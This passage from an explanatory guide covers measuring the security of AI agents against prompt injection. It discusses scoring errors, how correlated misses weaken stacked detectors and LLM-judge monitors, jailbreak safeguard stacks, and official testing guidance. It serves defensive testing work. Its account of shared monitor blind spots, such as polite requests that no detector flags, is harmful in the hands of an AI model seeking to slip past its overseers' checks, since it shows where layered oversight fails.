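Automatic scoring can produce both false positives and false negatives. In one of OWASP's examples, the tester asks for someone's phone number and searches the answer for any series of digits. That search would count an invoice number as a leak and miss a phone number written in words. Established benchmarks have errors too, and CAISI had to fix several bugs in AgentDojo's standard attack scenarios.

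A person should read every apparent leak and a random sample of the other runs, without seeing the automatic verdicts. The sample has to be fairly large. In the invented test above, the software recorded no leak in 992 runs. If a reviewer read 200 of them and found no leaks, the other 792 could still plausibly contain up to 13, more than the eight the software had counted.

### The arithmetic of two checks

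Suppose the email assistant has two text detectors, each of which misses 5% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless emails. Either detector can block an email, so an attack gets through only if both miss it, but one false alarm is enough to block a harmless email. If their errors are independent, the detectors together miss 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of attacks and block 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%, of harmless emails.

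Real detectors may share errors. For miss rates m₁ and m₂, Alotaibi and Ahmed give the exact chance that both miss the same attack:

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both detectors miss exactly the same attacks. Replacing the miss rates in the formula with false-positive rates gives the chance that both detectors flag the same harmless email. The table assumes the same correlation for misses and false positives.

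| Correlation | Attacks both miss | Harmless emails blocked |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0.25% | 1.99% |
| **0.43** | 2.3% | 1.6% |
| **1** | 5% | 1% |

Two detectors that share a blind spot can together miss far more attacks than two whose errors are independent. Suppose 4% of attacks are polite requests that neither detector ever flags, and each detector independently misses about 1% of the other attacks. Each detector then misses about 5% of all attacks, and together they miss 4.01%, 16 times the 0.25% expected if all their errors were independent. A third detector with the same blind spot would leave the combined miss rate at about 4% and add its own false alarms.

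An operator could instead block an email only when both detectors flag it. If the detectors' errors were independent, this would lower the FPR to 0.01% but raise the miss rate to 9.75%.

### Do real checks miss the same attacks?

Yang used 560 dangerous agent actions to test whether the miss rates of separate checks multiply. The checks were AgentTrust's rule engine, which compares actions with 174 text patterns, and four language models acting as judges.

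The rules missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions, and one judge missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. Two judges that each missed 10.5% would have missed 1.1% together if their errors were independent, but they missed 5.2%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43 between their errors.

Yang also converts each result into an equivalent number of independent checks:

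n = ln P(both miss) / ln g

where g is the geometric mean of the two miss rates. For the two judges, n is about 1.3, so the second judge added much less than a full independent check. For the rules and the judge, n is about 2.1.

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) warns that monitors built on the same model family share vulnerabilities. Yang's results suggest that using judges from different vendors doesn't solve the problem. All six pairs of judges shared more misses than chance would explain, including three pairs that combined models from two vendors. Some of this overlap may occur because certain actions are hard for any judge, but Yang's estimates of that share range from 32% to 62%, so the cause remains unclear.

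Improving one check may not improve the combination of checks. When Yang added a set of cloud-security rules, the rule engine's own miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals to a person as misses. But every dangerous action the new rules caught had already been caught by at least one judge in each panel of three, so the rules and judges together caught no more than before.

Yang's attackers did not adapt, so the good result for rules and a judge may not hold against an attacker who studies both. The rules had also been tuned or patched on most of the test data. On a separate collection, the rules missed 53% of dangerous actions.

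Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven jailbreak safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an old open model, both separately and as a complete stack. Estimates based on the individual safeguards understated how often attacks succeeded against the whole stack in every comparison with enough data. The estimates also put the stack's refusal rate for harmless test prompts at 60%, but it refused 83%. Such estimates can fail when one safeguard changes the text the next one receives.

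Even a direct measurement depends on the attacker. With one of the safeguards, a guard classifier, in place, the first kind of attack succeeded 3% of the time, while a second kind succeeded 19% of the time with one-thirtieth of the search budget. A tester can use the formula to plan a stack, but must attack the assembled application to measure its leak rate.

### Testing again after a change

A new model, prompt or tool can change any of these rates, so the tester should rerun the harmless tasks and fixed attacks after every change. After a larger change, such as giving the assistant a way to share files, the tester should also run a new adaptive test and update the list of exits.

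Some changes happen without the operator's knowledge. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 as one of the judges, but the service supplied Opus 4.8 for 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of these, the only sign of the switch was the response field that names the model. Testers can detect such a switch by logging that field for every call.

### What official and professional guidance asks for

On May 1, 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published joint guidance (CISA, 2026), titled *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026). The agencies recommend overlapping controls at every point where information enters or leaves the system, and logs of tool use that people can read. They also ask developers to test agents in a sandbox and to evaluate them with different tools, models and levels of access.

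David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and warns buyers to beware of products that claim to "stop" it. He recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output. Attackers usually have to refine an attack, so failed tool calls may reveal it early. A tester can check whether the test attacks trigger an alert, and how soon.

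The UK AI Security Institute recommends five steps: state the requirements, list the safeguards, document the evidence, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether all this is sufficient. It also recommends that third parties gather or review some of the evidence. The institute wrote these steps for safeguards against users who misuse a model, so an operator concerned about indirect injection also has to consider outsiders who put malicious instructions in content the model reads, such as emails.

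OWASP lets the operator decide what counts as a pass. A test fails if the harm is too severe to accept given the likelihood of the attack, and OWASP warns against dismissing rare but serious outcomes. An attack that succeeds but raises an alert may still be acceptable, depending on how quickly someone responds. Alerts are a weak defence against data theft, because the operator can't take back data that has already left.

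Official methods are still developing. In January 2026, CAISI (2026) asked the public for information on how to measure and improve the security of agent systems.

### What a test report should state

A reader can judge a test of a whole application only if the report states:

- the versions of the model, prompts, tools and checks, with all permissions and thresholds;
- the harms tested, and the attacker's access, knowledge, feedback and budget;
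- the number and source of the attacks and harmless items, and any known overlap with the detectors' training data;
- the FPR per item and per task, and the share of harmless tasks completed with the checks on and off;
- the number of attacks that ended at each stage, with referrals to a person counted separately;
- the number of leaks through each exit, with the attempts needed and the uncertainty in the rates;
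- how many automatic verdicts a person reviewed, and how many of them were wrong;
- every input, exit and kind of attack that the tester left out.
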